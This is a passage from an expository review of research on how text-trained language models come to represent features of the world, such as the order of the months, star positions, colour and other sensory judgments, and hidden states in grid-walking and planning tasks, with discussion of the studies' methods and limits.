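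where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The symmetry that the theory first took as an assumption now follows from the way the seasons affect vocabulary. As the number of seasonal words grows, so do the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves. Erasing the month pairs changes only 12 × 12 = 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, which is too few to disturb those waves much.

Karkada and colleagues tested this by building embeddings from just the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The model simplifies, since real words are not spread evenly over the year and don't all rise and fall in the same way, but these two results are good evidence for its main idea.

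### Word statistics or the structure of the world

The theory gives an unusually complete account of how one feature of the world, the order of the months, gets through text into a representation. People ski in winter and swim in summer, and they write about both. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix of word co-occurrence counts put the months in order.

On the sceptical reading, the circle is only word statistics. Counting and standard algebra are enough to produce it, so finding it in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model represents the year as anything more than a pattern of word use. Storan and colleagues' work on music gives this reading some support. They applied the same theory to the chords in 371 Bach chorales, which are not language and don't describe anything outside the music. Counts of how often chords occur near each other produced the circle of fifths,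 a standard diagram in music theory, and the average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.98.

On the other reading, the statistics have this form because the world does. The order of the months on the circle matches the calendar, and the experiment with the erased pairs shows that this order can come from words for weather and activities, without lists of months.

The experiments are consistent with reading these representations as statistical or as about the world, and the two readings conflict only if a representation can't be both. Researchers can decode the calendar from the circle of months, but a model could have that circle without representing why winter is cold.

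The representation also depends on what kind of text people write. In 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when asked which objects are close together in the sky. Storan and colleagues looked for the source of this arrangement in text. In their 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence was almost uncorrelated with closeness in the sky (0.01). In four observing guides totaling only 131,000 tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Embeddings from the guides matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 by chance. The activations of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, reached 0.92.

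Storan and colleagues chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts matched the sky, so the result doesn't show how common such texts are. But it does show that a small amount of the right kind of writing can contain a feature that is missing from a far larger general sample. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, or roughly 4 to 8 million tokens, would be enough to match the model, and a large model's training data could easily include that much.

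### What changes when a model reads a sentence

Because "May" is also a verb, its static vector lies away from the month's place on the circle. Gemma 2 2B's representation of "May" is also displaced when the model receives the word alone. When the word follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this, because it doesn't account for how context changes a representation.

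Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, argue that an explanation has to include attention. They measured the average attention from each word to each other word, then used these averages to predict how a word's typical activations change through a model's layers. The predictions worked well for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and better than predictions from co-occurrence. But average attention is strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which may be why co-occurrence counts predict so much about real models.

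Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention in three Pythia models with its averages. Early in training, this didn't make the models worse at predicting text. Later it did, as the models began to rely on what was particular to each passage. Co-occurrence can therefore explain much of the average position of "October" in a model's representations, but not how a given sentence shifts that position.

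The theory also gives positions only to words that occur in the text, so it doesn't imply that the space between two words means anything. In static embeddings, intermediate words can fill the gaps. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 fell along the predicted curves. The days of the week in language models seem to be different. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a point between Tuesday and Wednesday in Llama-3.1-8B represents late Tuesday. They moved the activation for a day up to halfway towards its neighbour, then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted time changed by at most about a minute. An equally large change in a separate direction, which distinguishes early from late, changed it by one to two hours.

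Ordinary text also left the gaps between weekdays mostly empty. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six. The preceding words mostly shifted the representations of all seven days together, without changing their arrangement. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, rather than a continuous ring.

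The circle also doesn't show how a model calculates with months. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions about what day or month comes a certain time after another. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism to add months that it uses for other sums. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

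Features that vary continuously in the world may behave differently from weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving a model's activations along the curves for colour and temperature changes its answers smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes for weekdays when they altered a layer near the output, so the choice of layer could explain some of the difference. They left colour for future work.

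## Colour, sound, touch and movement in models trained on text

Many sentences reflect the order of the months. Fewer are likely to reflect the smell of a rose or the way the body turns when throwing a ball, because people learn such features by sensing and moving and rarely need to describe them. If text preserves even these features, it can probably preserve most others.

A probe can learn to predict a town's latitude because latitude is a number, but most sensations have no agreed scale. Researchers therefore often compare which things a model and a person treat as similar instead.

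### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two systems through the distances within each one. Suppose people judge how different red, orange and blue look, and a researcher measures the distances between two models' activations for the same words. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
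|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Red and blue | 90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Orange and blue | 100 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The units differ, so only the order of the distances matters. A common score for this is Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in the opposite order) / all comparisons

Three pairs allow three comparisons. Model A orders the pairs as people do, so its τ is 1. Model B also places red and orange closest together but reverses the other two pairs. Two comparisons therefore match and one does not, so its τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A random order gives 0 on average.

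The method doesn't train a probe on the true colours, so a good score can't come from information that a probe supplied. But it tests only relative positions. A mirror image has the same distances as the original, so the method couldn't distinguish the two maps of Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dell.

### Colour words in early language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied this method to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models from 2020 or earlier. Their human data came from a survey in which 51 Americans named 330 colour chips. They placed each of the 18 most common colour words at the average position of its chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. To represent each word in the models, they put it into 366 simple sentences of the form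 "the skirt is red" and averaged the activations.

The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached a τ of 0.24 and 0.23, which means they put about 62 per cent of comparisons in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the models had some information about how colours relate. However, fastText, a set of static word embeddings, also scored 0.23. These scores hardly support Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that language models capture colour markedly better than simple word statistics do.

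They also fitted a linear map from the activations to the colours of the chips, and the scores look much higher. BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78 (the share of variance explained, minus the share explained when the colours were shuffled), but simple co-occurrence counts reached 0.70 to 0.72. There is also reason to distrust all these numbers, because the researchers represented each chip by averaging the vectors for the names that people gave it. If 40 people called a chip "blue" and 11 called it "purple", its vector was mostly the one for "blue". A linear map can learn one colour for each name and mix those colours in the same proportions, which would work about as well if the names had random vectors. Shuffling the colours doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between a chip's colour and its names.

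The similarity scores are therefore the better evidence, and they show a weak match. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones, and weaker for words that often appear in fixed phrases such as "Red Army". Words that appear more often in plain statements such as "The banana is yellow" did not match any better than others.

### Asking models about sights, sounds and tastes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) measured models' answers instead of their activations. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli are, from 0 to 1. The six domains were pitch, loudness, timbre, spoken consonants, colour and taste, so four concern hearing and none covers touch, smell or movement. Each prompt described the stimuli in writing and included three human ratings as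 examples.

The highlighted correlations with human judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The consonant score is better than it looks, because the judgments of separate groups of people correlated at only 0.46.

The three highest correlations come from domains where numbers can describe a stimulus. The prompts gave colours as codes such as #FF0000, which lists the amounts of red, green and blue. The tones in the loudness data ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels. A model could do well on these domains by comparing the numbers. Flavours such as quinine and instruments such as the oboe have no such code, and the models did worse on them.

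Matching human judgments of pitch takes more than comparing how close two frequencies are. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as unusually similar, although one has twice the frequency of the other, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at that interval. The models may have learned this from writing about music, but text would still have preserved a fact about how notes sound.

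GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, beat the average of the older models by 0.15 on colour and by 0.16 on both pitch and taste. One might expect training on images to help most with colour. Since colour improved no more than pitch or taste, Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training on text.

### From emotion to the senses to movement

The most systematic study of these features is Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, in versions from 2023 or soon after. They received nearly the same instructions as the people in two earlier surveys, which had 829 and 3,500 participants.

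For each feature, the researchers asked whether a model's ratings agreed with one person's ratings as well as another person's did. The last column counts the pairs of one model and one feature for which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of feature | Features | Example | Model did as well as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7, including pleasantness, emotional arousal and size | How exciting or calming is "flower"? | 16 of 28 |
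| Sensory | 6: touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and sensations inside the body | How much do people experience "flower" by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 5: movements of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head | How much do people experience "flower" through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on sensory and motor features came from GPT-4. For touch, sight and arm movements, its ratings agreed with individual people's ratings better than people's ratings agreed with each other. This is possible because individual ratings are noisy, so a model close to the average can agree with most people fairly well.

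Xu, Peng and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis on each kind of feature. This takes several senses into account at once, so "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even if people strongly associate all three with smell. For the two GPT models, similarity to people was slightly lower on the sensory features than on the non-sensorimotor ones, and much lower on the motor features. For the Google models, it was much lower on both the sensory and the motor features, with no clear difference between those two kinds. So a steady decline from emotion to the senses to movement describes the GPT models better than the Google ones.

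They suggest that movement may have come out worst because people describe it less often in writing, or because people learn about it mainly by using their bodies. The ratings can't separate these explanations.

The ratings also measure how strongly people connect a word with a sense, so they contain little information about the sensation. A model could correctly rate "rose" high for smell without having any information about how a rose smells different from lavender. Accurate ratings would therefore be modest evidence that a model preserves sensory features, while inaccurate ones would be stronger evidence that it doesn't. This is because connecting a word with a sense is easier than distinguishing between sensations.

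GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, so Xu, Peng and colleagues looked for an effect of visual training. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with sight in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the features related to sight. A feature's correlation with sight explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

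This fits the idea that images helped, but each newer model differed from the older one in many other ways, and the paper describes the analysis as a pilot. That idea also does not fit well with the finding by Marjieh and colleagues that GPT-4 improved as much on pitch and taste as on colour. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4 on the ratings.

### Human-like concepts from text prediction

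Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they argue that a model can form human-like concepts purely by predicting text. They mainly studied the activations of Meta's Llama-3-70B, in a version trained only to predict text. They gave the model a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", preceded by examples of other descriptions, each paired with the right word. With 24 examples, the model produced the right word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers treated the activations from which it predicted the word as its representation of the concept.

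In one test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The researchers found the two objects whose representations in the model were most similar and took the third as the model's choice. The model's choice matched the human choice 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, even an ideal predictor would reach only about 67.7 per cent.

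The model therefore closed about 56 per cent of the gap between guessing and the best possible score. Static word embeddings closed about 30 per cent, and fixed vectors, one for each meaning of a word, closed about 48 per cent. So much of the model's advantage over word embeddings could come from identifying which meaning of a word applies, as with place names that several towns share.

The activations could also be used to sort objects into broad categories, such as animals or food, with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for word embeddings. Rankings based on the activations, such as animals by speed, had a median correlation of 0.82 with human ratings across 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

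The two studies' results differ partly because they asked different questions. Most of the tests by Xu, Zhang and colleagues depend on what kind of thing an object is. Someone can tell that a toaster doesn't belong with a cheetah and a leopard without knowing how fur feels. The other study asked about each sense and each part of the body separately, so knowing what kind of thing an object is helped less. It also relied on the models' answers, which may omit information that their activations contain. Its two text-only models were also older than Llama-3-70B.

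The results also conflict less than the titles suggest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that their model differed from people most on colour, followed by texture and shape. They note that people born blind also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. Both studies are consistent with text preserving what kind of thing something is better than how it looks or feels.

### Rating a feature and producing it

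More recent models are much better at rating sensory features. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". For the six models with the highest averages, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ratings of the sensory features correlated with people's ratings at 0.84 to 0.89. For movement, the same models' correlations were only 0.12 to 0.58.

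These results also allow a better test of whether images are necessary, because some of the models come from the same family:

| Model | Training data | Sensory features | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | Text | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | Text | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Text and images | 0.64 | 0.60 |

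Among the text-only models, the larger ones did far better on sensory features. Qwen3 8B did much better than the image-trained model of the same size, though their training also differed in other ways. Training on images is therefore not necessary for good sensory ratings. The best text-only models since GPT-3.5 and PaLM can recover how strongly words relate to the senses, though it was reasonable to conclude from those two that text-only models couldn't.

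Movement remains a weakness, but the movement score rests on a single feature, which the study calls self-motion. Larger models often did worse on it than smaller ones from the same company. The larger models are unlikely to have less information about movement, so they may interpret the statement differently.

The ratings were a follow-up to the study's main experiments, in which Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether models draw on such information when the prompt doesn't name the feature. They repeated an experiment in which people read an abstract noun and list four things that come to mind. For "sympathy", the example in the instructions, these are "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories:

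- things that people sense or do, such as a hug
- social situations, such as being with friends
- emotions and other inner states, such as joy
- verbal associations, such as the sun

For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the answers fell into each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's. The best of the 21 models reached an average correlation of about 0.37 over 293 nouns. The correlation between two groups of people would be an estimated 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and different categories, the models reached at most 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people.

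The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They roughly matched people in how often they mentioned things one can sense or do, but attached them to different nouns. Larger models did no better. For example, Qwen3 8B came second in the first experiment, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Some details of the method could have lowered the scores. The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations. Another model sorted most of the answers into categories and agreed with a human expert only 67 per cent of the time. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap. The second experiment confirmed the result with a different design, and the averages hardly changed when people categorised the answers from three of the models instead.

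The gap is also narrower for concrete words. In the second experiment, the models scored 0.29 to 0.53 on words for physical things, so the low scores on abstract words aren't representative of all model output.

Chlapanis and colleagues think the gap is a natural result of training to predict text and that more such training is unlikely to close it. They may be right, but the experiments can't establish this, because companies also train chat models to be good assistants, which could make the models' word lists less emotional and more alike. Testing models before and after that stage would help separate the two causes.

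Whatever the cause of the difference between the tasks, a model may correctly connect a word with a sense or an emotion when a question mentions that feature, yet not use the connection when it chooses its own words. A good rating therefore shows that the information is available for one kind of question, but not that it shapes the model's language in general.

The researchers also split the activations of two small Gemma 3 models into many separate components. Some components correlated with human ratings of sensory, emotional and social features, at about 0.6 to 0.8 for most features. The researchers picked the best matches from a large number of components, which makes high correlations easier to find. Still, the result suggests that some of the missing information is present in the activations while the models produce their lists.

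### Whether text and image models converge

If text preserves much of how the world looks, a model trained on text and one trained on pictures should come to organise things in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that this is already happening. Their Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, holds that models with different data, designs and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, a caption and a photograph are partial records of the same events, and a good enough model of either will reflect those events.

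The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it makes a claim about trained networks that researchers can measure directly. To do so, they take a set of pictures with captions, give the captions to a language model and the pictures to an image model, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in both. The score is

alignment = average over all items of (neighbours that both models share / k)

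If k is 10 and five of a picture's ten nearest neighbours are also among its caption's ten, that item scores 0.5. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01, since each neighbour has about a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other list.

But a score well above chance doesn't require a detailed match. Suppose the items fall into 32 topics of 32 items each, and both models group them by topic but order them at random within each topic. The models would share about 10 in 31 neighbours and score 0.32. The latitude probes had the same problem, because they could score well above chance by sorting towns into countries. The score also ignores everything beyond the nearest neighbours, so two models could place the same foods near each other but differ on whether food is closer to animals or to buildings.

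Huh and colleagues found that text and image models became more similar as they became more capable. In later work that partly supports this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with dozens of other language models and found that those organised more like it tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning. But models can converge with each other without converging on a human view of the world. In experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues, when models from different companies produced properties of abstract nouns, their answers resembled each other far more than they resembled people's answers.

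The main objection is that shared human data could explain the convergence. People take the photographs and write the text, and they choose similar subjects for both, such as food, pets, famous buildings and each other. Text and image models could agree because their data reflect the same human interests and scale, even if neither has found the one correct way to describe reality. For example, newspapers print many reports and pictures of aeroplane crashes, so a text model and an image model could both overestimate how common crashes are.

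This objection is strong against the claim about a single model of reality. It is weaker against the narrower claim that text preserves visual features, because the records still depend on what things look like. But models can converge only on information that both records contain. If captions rarely mention which side of the dog the cat is on, the image model will have information that a model trained on the captions lacks.

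Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that a prompt can make a text-only model's representations more similar to an image model's. They gave captions to Qwen3 models with instructions to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described, and averaged each model's activations over the 128 tokens it wrote in response. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the instruction to imagine seeing raised alignment with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and lowered alignment with BEATs, a model trained only on sounds. The instruction to imagine hearing had the reverse effect.

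Their example of "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a rice dish, helps explain the result. Without the instruction to see, the model wrote about the dish's origins, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, it described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the neighbours included pancakes with blackberries and spaghetti with pulled pork. An image model would also group a picture of the dish with other food.

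Alignment depends on the sensory details being appropriate. It fell when Wang and colleagues removed the sensory words from the responses, and also when they added ten random visual words to each caption. The model must therefore have learned from text what many of the things in the captions look like, at least well enough to describe them. The instruction also raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on questions about pictures that it knew only from captions, from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent.

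However, the instruction lowered alignment when the researchers used the activations from the prompt alone. Alignment improved only after the model had written its description, so the improvement may come mostly from the text of the description. One could test this by giving the finished descriptions to a second language model, without the instruction to see. If the second model's activations matched the image model's just as well, the instruction would have made the first model write down visual facts it had learned, without making its activations any more like perception than those of a model reading the same text.

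## What next-word prediction requires a model to keep

Text-only models seem to learn more about what kind of thing an object is than about how it looks or moves. Their training rewards them for predicting text, whether or not they represent the world well, so it helps to ask which features a perfect predictor would have to track. For some simple processes, researchers can work out the exact answer and have compared it with what trained networks represent.

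### Histories that a predictor can merge

Suppose two stories begin "Anna put the key in the red box and left the room" and "Anna put the key in the blue box and left the room". The next sentence probably starts the same way in both, perhaps with "When" or "Later". But "she opened the red box and took out the key" is much more likely to appear later in the first story than in the second. Someone could therefore guess the next word without distinguishing the two openings, but would need to distinguish them to guess the rest of the story.

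A summary of a history is sufficient for prediction if it gives the same probabilities for everything that follows as the full history does. Two histories h and h′ can therefore share a summary if

P(w₁w₂…wₙ | h) = P(w₁w₂…wₙ | h′)

for every possible continuation, however long. Agreement on the next word requires this only for n = 1. Some models trained on game moves do merge positions that allow the same legal next moves, which causes trouble on new tasks.

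Training on the next word may seem to require only the weaker kind of agreement, but the probability of a longer continuation is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁w₂ | h) = P(w₁ | h) × P(w₂ | h w₁)

A model that predicts the next word perfectly after every history also predicts every longer continuation perfectly, so it must eventually distinguish the red box from the blue one. When it must do so depends on its design. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps only its current state, so that state must preserve the box's colour through every sentence until a prediction depends on it. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can use attention to look back at the word "red" when the colour becomes relevant. Its activations at the end of the first sentence could therefore omit the colour without making any later prediction worse.

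Training can still lead a model's activations to contain information that helps predict words beyond the next one. As Conklin and colleagues point out, the model uses activations from earlier positions in a text when it processes later ones. When it predicts a later word badly, the correction also changes how it computes the earlier activations.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A belief state is the set of probabilities of a process's hidden states, given what someone has observed so far. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the two types of coin are equally likely. After one head, the probability that the coin is the first type is

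(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The next flip is then heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same calculation works for longer histories:

| Flips so far | Probability of the first type | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Head, head | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| Head, tail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head, head, tail | 0.9 | 0.82 |

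Suppose a coin is one of two types, the first landing heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. The order of the flips makes no difference, so to predict the next flip, a predictor only needs to keep the number of heads minus the number of tails, however long the record is. If some coins are copper and others silver, and the metal doesn't affect the flips, the predictor doesn't need to keep the metal. Similarly, a language model can predict the next word without keeping world features that never affect the text.

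For this coin, the probability of heads on the next flip determines the belief, so merging histories by the next flip gives the same result as merging them by the whole future. In some other processes, the results differ. One such process prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor of the whole future has to remember it because the third bit depends on both.

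Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether networks represent such beliefs. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from processes with hidden states. A belief about three hidden states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. According to the summary in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a linear map from the activations recovered the belief, even where different beliefs implied the same probabilities for the next symbol, as in the process with the three bits. Follow-up work in 2025 found similar representations in recurrent networks.

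These results show that training a network to predict the next symbol can lead it to represent the hidden states that produce the symbols, along with the uncertainty about those states. However, the networks learned from artificial sequences whose exact rules researchers knew. Nobody knows the corresponding rules for English, so researchers cannot compute the correct belief state after a paragraph of ordinary prose and compare it with a language model's activations.

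### Walkers on a grid

The grid-walker study used a process whose hidden structure is a small map. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps, each one square north, south, east or west. In the simplest version, the walker must finish where it started, and all such routes are equally likely. Small transformers received the first few moves as tokens and learned to predict the next one.

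The walker's position and the number of moves taken are enough to predict the rest of the route. Predicting only the next move requires less information. Suppose one walker is 4 squares east of the start after 8 moves, with 12 left, and another is 5 squares east after 5 moves, with 15 left. Let x be the distance east and y the distance north. Each move raises or lowers both x + y and x − y by 1, not necessarily in the same direction, and a move west lowers both.

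The first walker has to bring x + y and x − y from 4 to 0 in 12 moves, so 8 of those moves must lower x + y and 8 must lower x − y. The next move lowers each independently with probability 8/12, or 2/3, so it lowers both, which means going west, with probability 4/9. The second walker has to bring both quantities from 5 to 0 in 15 moves, which takes 10 moves that lower each. Since 10/15 is also 2/3, the second walker has the same probability as the first of going in each direction, but the first must be home three moves sooner. A model could therefore represent the two walkers identically if it only had to predict the next move, but it would have to distinguish them to predict the whole route.

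The transformers predicted the next move as well as possible, but they also represented more than that task requires. Just after the first attention step, a linear probe could read the walker's average movement east and north per step, along with the logarithm of the number of steps. These three numbers determine the position and the time. In the reverse test, the three numbers predicted the activations with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99, so the activations contained little besides position and time. A probe that only reads out position couldn't have shown this.

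A sharper test used obstacles to block the squares one and three steps east and west of the centre. The walker can then move only north or south, with equal probability, from the centre and from the squares two steps east and west of it. The probabilities for the next move are the same on all three squares, but only one of them is the destination. The activations still distinguished the three squares.

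Attention can compute this information easily. The transformers gave roughly equal weight to every move so far and averaged them, so three moves east and one north became 0.75 east and 0.25 north. Averaging discards the order of the moves, which doesn't matter for future moves, and keeps the position. Later layers converted the position into predictions for the next move. Networks trained on different versions of the task had nearly the same arrangement of activations just after attention. The best-trained ones scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical apart from rotation and size. The arrangements diverged afterwards. In networks with one layer, the score between the simplest version and the one with obstacles fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

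The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted the moves equally well. Probes could recover position and time from these networks too, but the networks mixed both with other information and didn't represent them at a separate stage. The training objective therefore doesn't determine how easily a probe, or perhaps a new task, could use a network's representation of the state of its world.

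The grid is a favourable case for finding a map, because the moves determine the walker's position exactly. Text rarely determines the state of the world so completely. The study also didn't test the networks on grids or routes unlike those in their training, and none of the networks learned from natural language.

### What models keep when they plan from text

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) found that models trained on natural language kept less. It tested them on a planning task called REPLACE. The prompt describes a row of containers, the objects in them, the model's position in the row and the arrangement it should produce. The model then writes a list of actions, such as moving left or picking up an object.

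In one of their examples, the row has five containers. The model has just moved to the second, which holds a creature and a letter. Only the creature belongs there, so the best next action is to pick up the letter. Li and colleagues distinguish descriptions of this situation by what they allow someone to do:

- The full state gives the position and intended position of every object, the name of every container, and where the model is.
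- A general description drops only details that no action can affect or depend on, such as the containers' names. It still allows someone to predict the result of any action.
- A goal-oriented description says what is nearby and which containers the model still has to visit. Someone could use it to rank the possible actions, but not to work out where everything would be afterwards.
- The narrowest description gives only the next object to move and where it is, which is enough to choose the best action.

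They trained small neural networks as probes on the activations from which the models predicted their next action. The table shows results for Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, first with two worked examples in its prompt and then after fine-tuning (additional training) on the task. A score of 0 is chance level, and 100 is perfect.

| Feature | Part of the general description? | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
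|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object to move | No | 18 | 92 |
| Which object to move next | No | 12 | 80 |
| Containers still to visit | No | 0 | 59 |
| The model's position in the row | Yes | 17 | 98 |
| Where every object is now | Yes | 4 | 8 |
| Names of the containers | No | 21 | 18 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of problems the model solved from 3 to 88 per cent. Almost all the features that became easier to decode were ones the model needed to choose actions. Accuracy in decoding the positions of all the objects stayed close to chance, although a complete model of this small world would include those positions. The other models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

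A second experiment supports the idea that the goal determines what a model keeps. The objects' colours are irrelevant in the original task, but Li and colleagues created a version in which the model also had to paint objects particular colours. The probe could then partly decode whether a nearby object was not yet a given colour, scoring 38, compared with 0 for a model trained on the original task. The probe still couldn't decode the objects' colours in general.

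Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the models mostly discard the general state of the world while producing an answer. Probes could decode where each object was, with a score of 96, from the fine-tuned model's activations at the words for the objects in the prompt. The model had therefore represented these positions, and its attention could return to them, but it didn't copy all of them into the activations that produce the next action. We would expect this of a transformer, which can keep the colour of Anna's box in the activations at the word "red" until it needs it.

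Fine-tuning also makes the result less informative about ordinary next-word prediction, because the models trained on lists of good actions for this one task. The best evidence without fine-tuning comes from the larger of two Microsoft Phi-3 models, which solved 19 per cent of the problems. The probes decoded its position with a score of 76 and the direction of the next object with a score of 60, but the positions of all the objects with a score of only 8. The preference for goal-oriented features was therefore present without fine-tuning, though weaker. The probes also decoded the containers' names with a score of 40, so the model kept some useless information.

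All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to current ones, which are better at such tasks. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini on mazes described in text. Gemini solved 80 to 86 per cent of small mazes (5 by 5 to 7 by 7 grids) when it reasoned step by step and the prompt described each maze by which squares connect. The study also found large inconsistencies in the models' spatial reasoning. It measured only the models' answers, so it does not show what their activations contained.

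Step-by-step reasoning also changes what a model has to keep at any one moment. A model that writes "the letter is now in the third box" can use that sentence later, just as it can use the prompt. The distinction between what a model has represented somewhere and what it uses to predict the next word should therefore still apply to newer models, although the scores for particular features may not.

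### Compression towards the text that follows

In the coin and grid examples, researchers can work out exactly which histories a predictor may merge. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, but it is possible to estimate how much a model's activations retain in total. Conklin and colleagues, whose study of training as lossy compression came up earlier, did this with the information bottleneck. They judge a model by the ratio

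I(activations; following text) / I(activations; preceding text)

The ratio is high when a model uses few bits to store details of the preceding text that don't help predict what comes next. In the earlier example of the blurred thermometer, the ratio is 1 for "cold" and "warm" and 0 for the words for odd and even readings.

The target of the compression is therefore the text that follows. Conklin and colleagues would ideally use all of it, but long passages rarely occur twice in their sample of 10,000 web texts, so their probabilities can't be estimated. They instead use windows of one to four tokens on both sides. Late in training, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 both approached what they treat as the limit.

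That limit is an assumption, because the real one is too difficult to compute for natural language. They instead use a straight line on which each bit about the preceding text supplies one bit about the following text. They acknowledge that the true limit could be lower, in which case the models would be even closer to optimal than they look.

The short windows cause a more serious problem, because the data-processing inequality keeps the ratio at or below 1 only if the window of preceding text includes everything that the activations depend on. Suppose a text alternates between two random letters, as in "QFQFQF". At each F, a model could represent only the Q before it. These activations would contain full information about the next letter and none about the current one, so with a window of one token the ratio would have no upper limit. Some estimates for windows of four tokens appear to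 exceed 1, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing models, or stages of training, than for showing that any model is optimal. Conklin and colleagues likewise use their estimates of information for comparison, without claiming that the absolute values are exact.

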